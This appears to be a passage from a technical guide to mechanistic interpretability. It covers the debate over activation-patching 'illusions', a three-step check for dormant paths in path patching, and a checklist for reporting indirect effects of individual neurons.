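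Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's ordinary activity may vary in directions that the next weights ignore, and that standard activation patching copies that variation too. They found the evidence from real models weak. On a task of choosing between two names, the directions found in GPT-2's feed-forward layers produced the intended answer on at most 4.2% of swaps, although GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the names right. These are fair objections to the test and the examples, but the problem remains for an analyst who wants to know which path the model uses in ordinary runs, because a patch can activate a path that those runs don't use.

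Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of copying part of a state with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts move the output in the opposite direction. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the final state along one learned direction moved the output three times as far as copying the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training that rewards a larger effect.

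You couldn't detect the problem in the three-unit example from the reference alone, because the patched direction and the whole state both change the output by 4. The remaining directions show more, since $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$ contributes −4 and the third unit contributes +4, and these cancel.

A neuron's write vector comes from the model itself, not from a search for vectors with a large effect. But path patching still gives a later block an input that occurs in neither full run, because the neuron's change arrives without the responses that normally accompany it. Checking for dormant paths takes three steps.

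1. Record the activations of the receiving block's neurons in the path-patched run.
2. Compare each one with its values in the two full runs and with its range on ordinary text.
3. Hold the neurons that fall outside both at their original values, and repeat the patch.

If the effect disappears in the third step, it depended on activity that the model rarely or never produces. In the three-unit network, the second unit would be easy to spot because its value would be 2, while every real input gives 0. Blocking also creates a mixed state, so the same check applies to the layers after a held block.

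### What to report

A report of an indirect path from a neuron should contain:

- the prompts, the token pair, the neuron's position and the replacement value, with the final scale either held or recomputed throughout;
- the direct, total and indirect effects, with their signs and their spread across prompts;
- the blocking and path-patching results for every later feed-forward block, including those that did nothing, and the result of holding all of them together;
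- the effect with all later attention outputs held;
- the same tests on control blocks or randomly chosen neurons;
- the positive and negative totals for the later neurons, measured on prompts that played no part in choosing them;
- any later activations outside their normal range and, if a transcoder was used, the share of the effect in its error.
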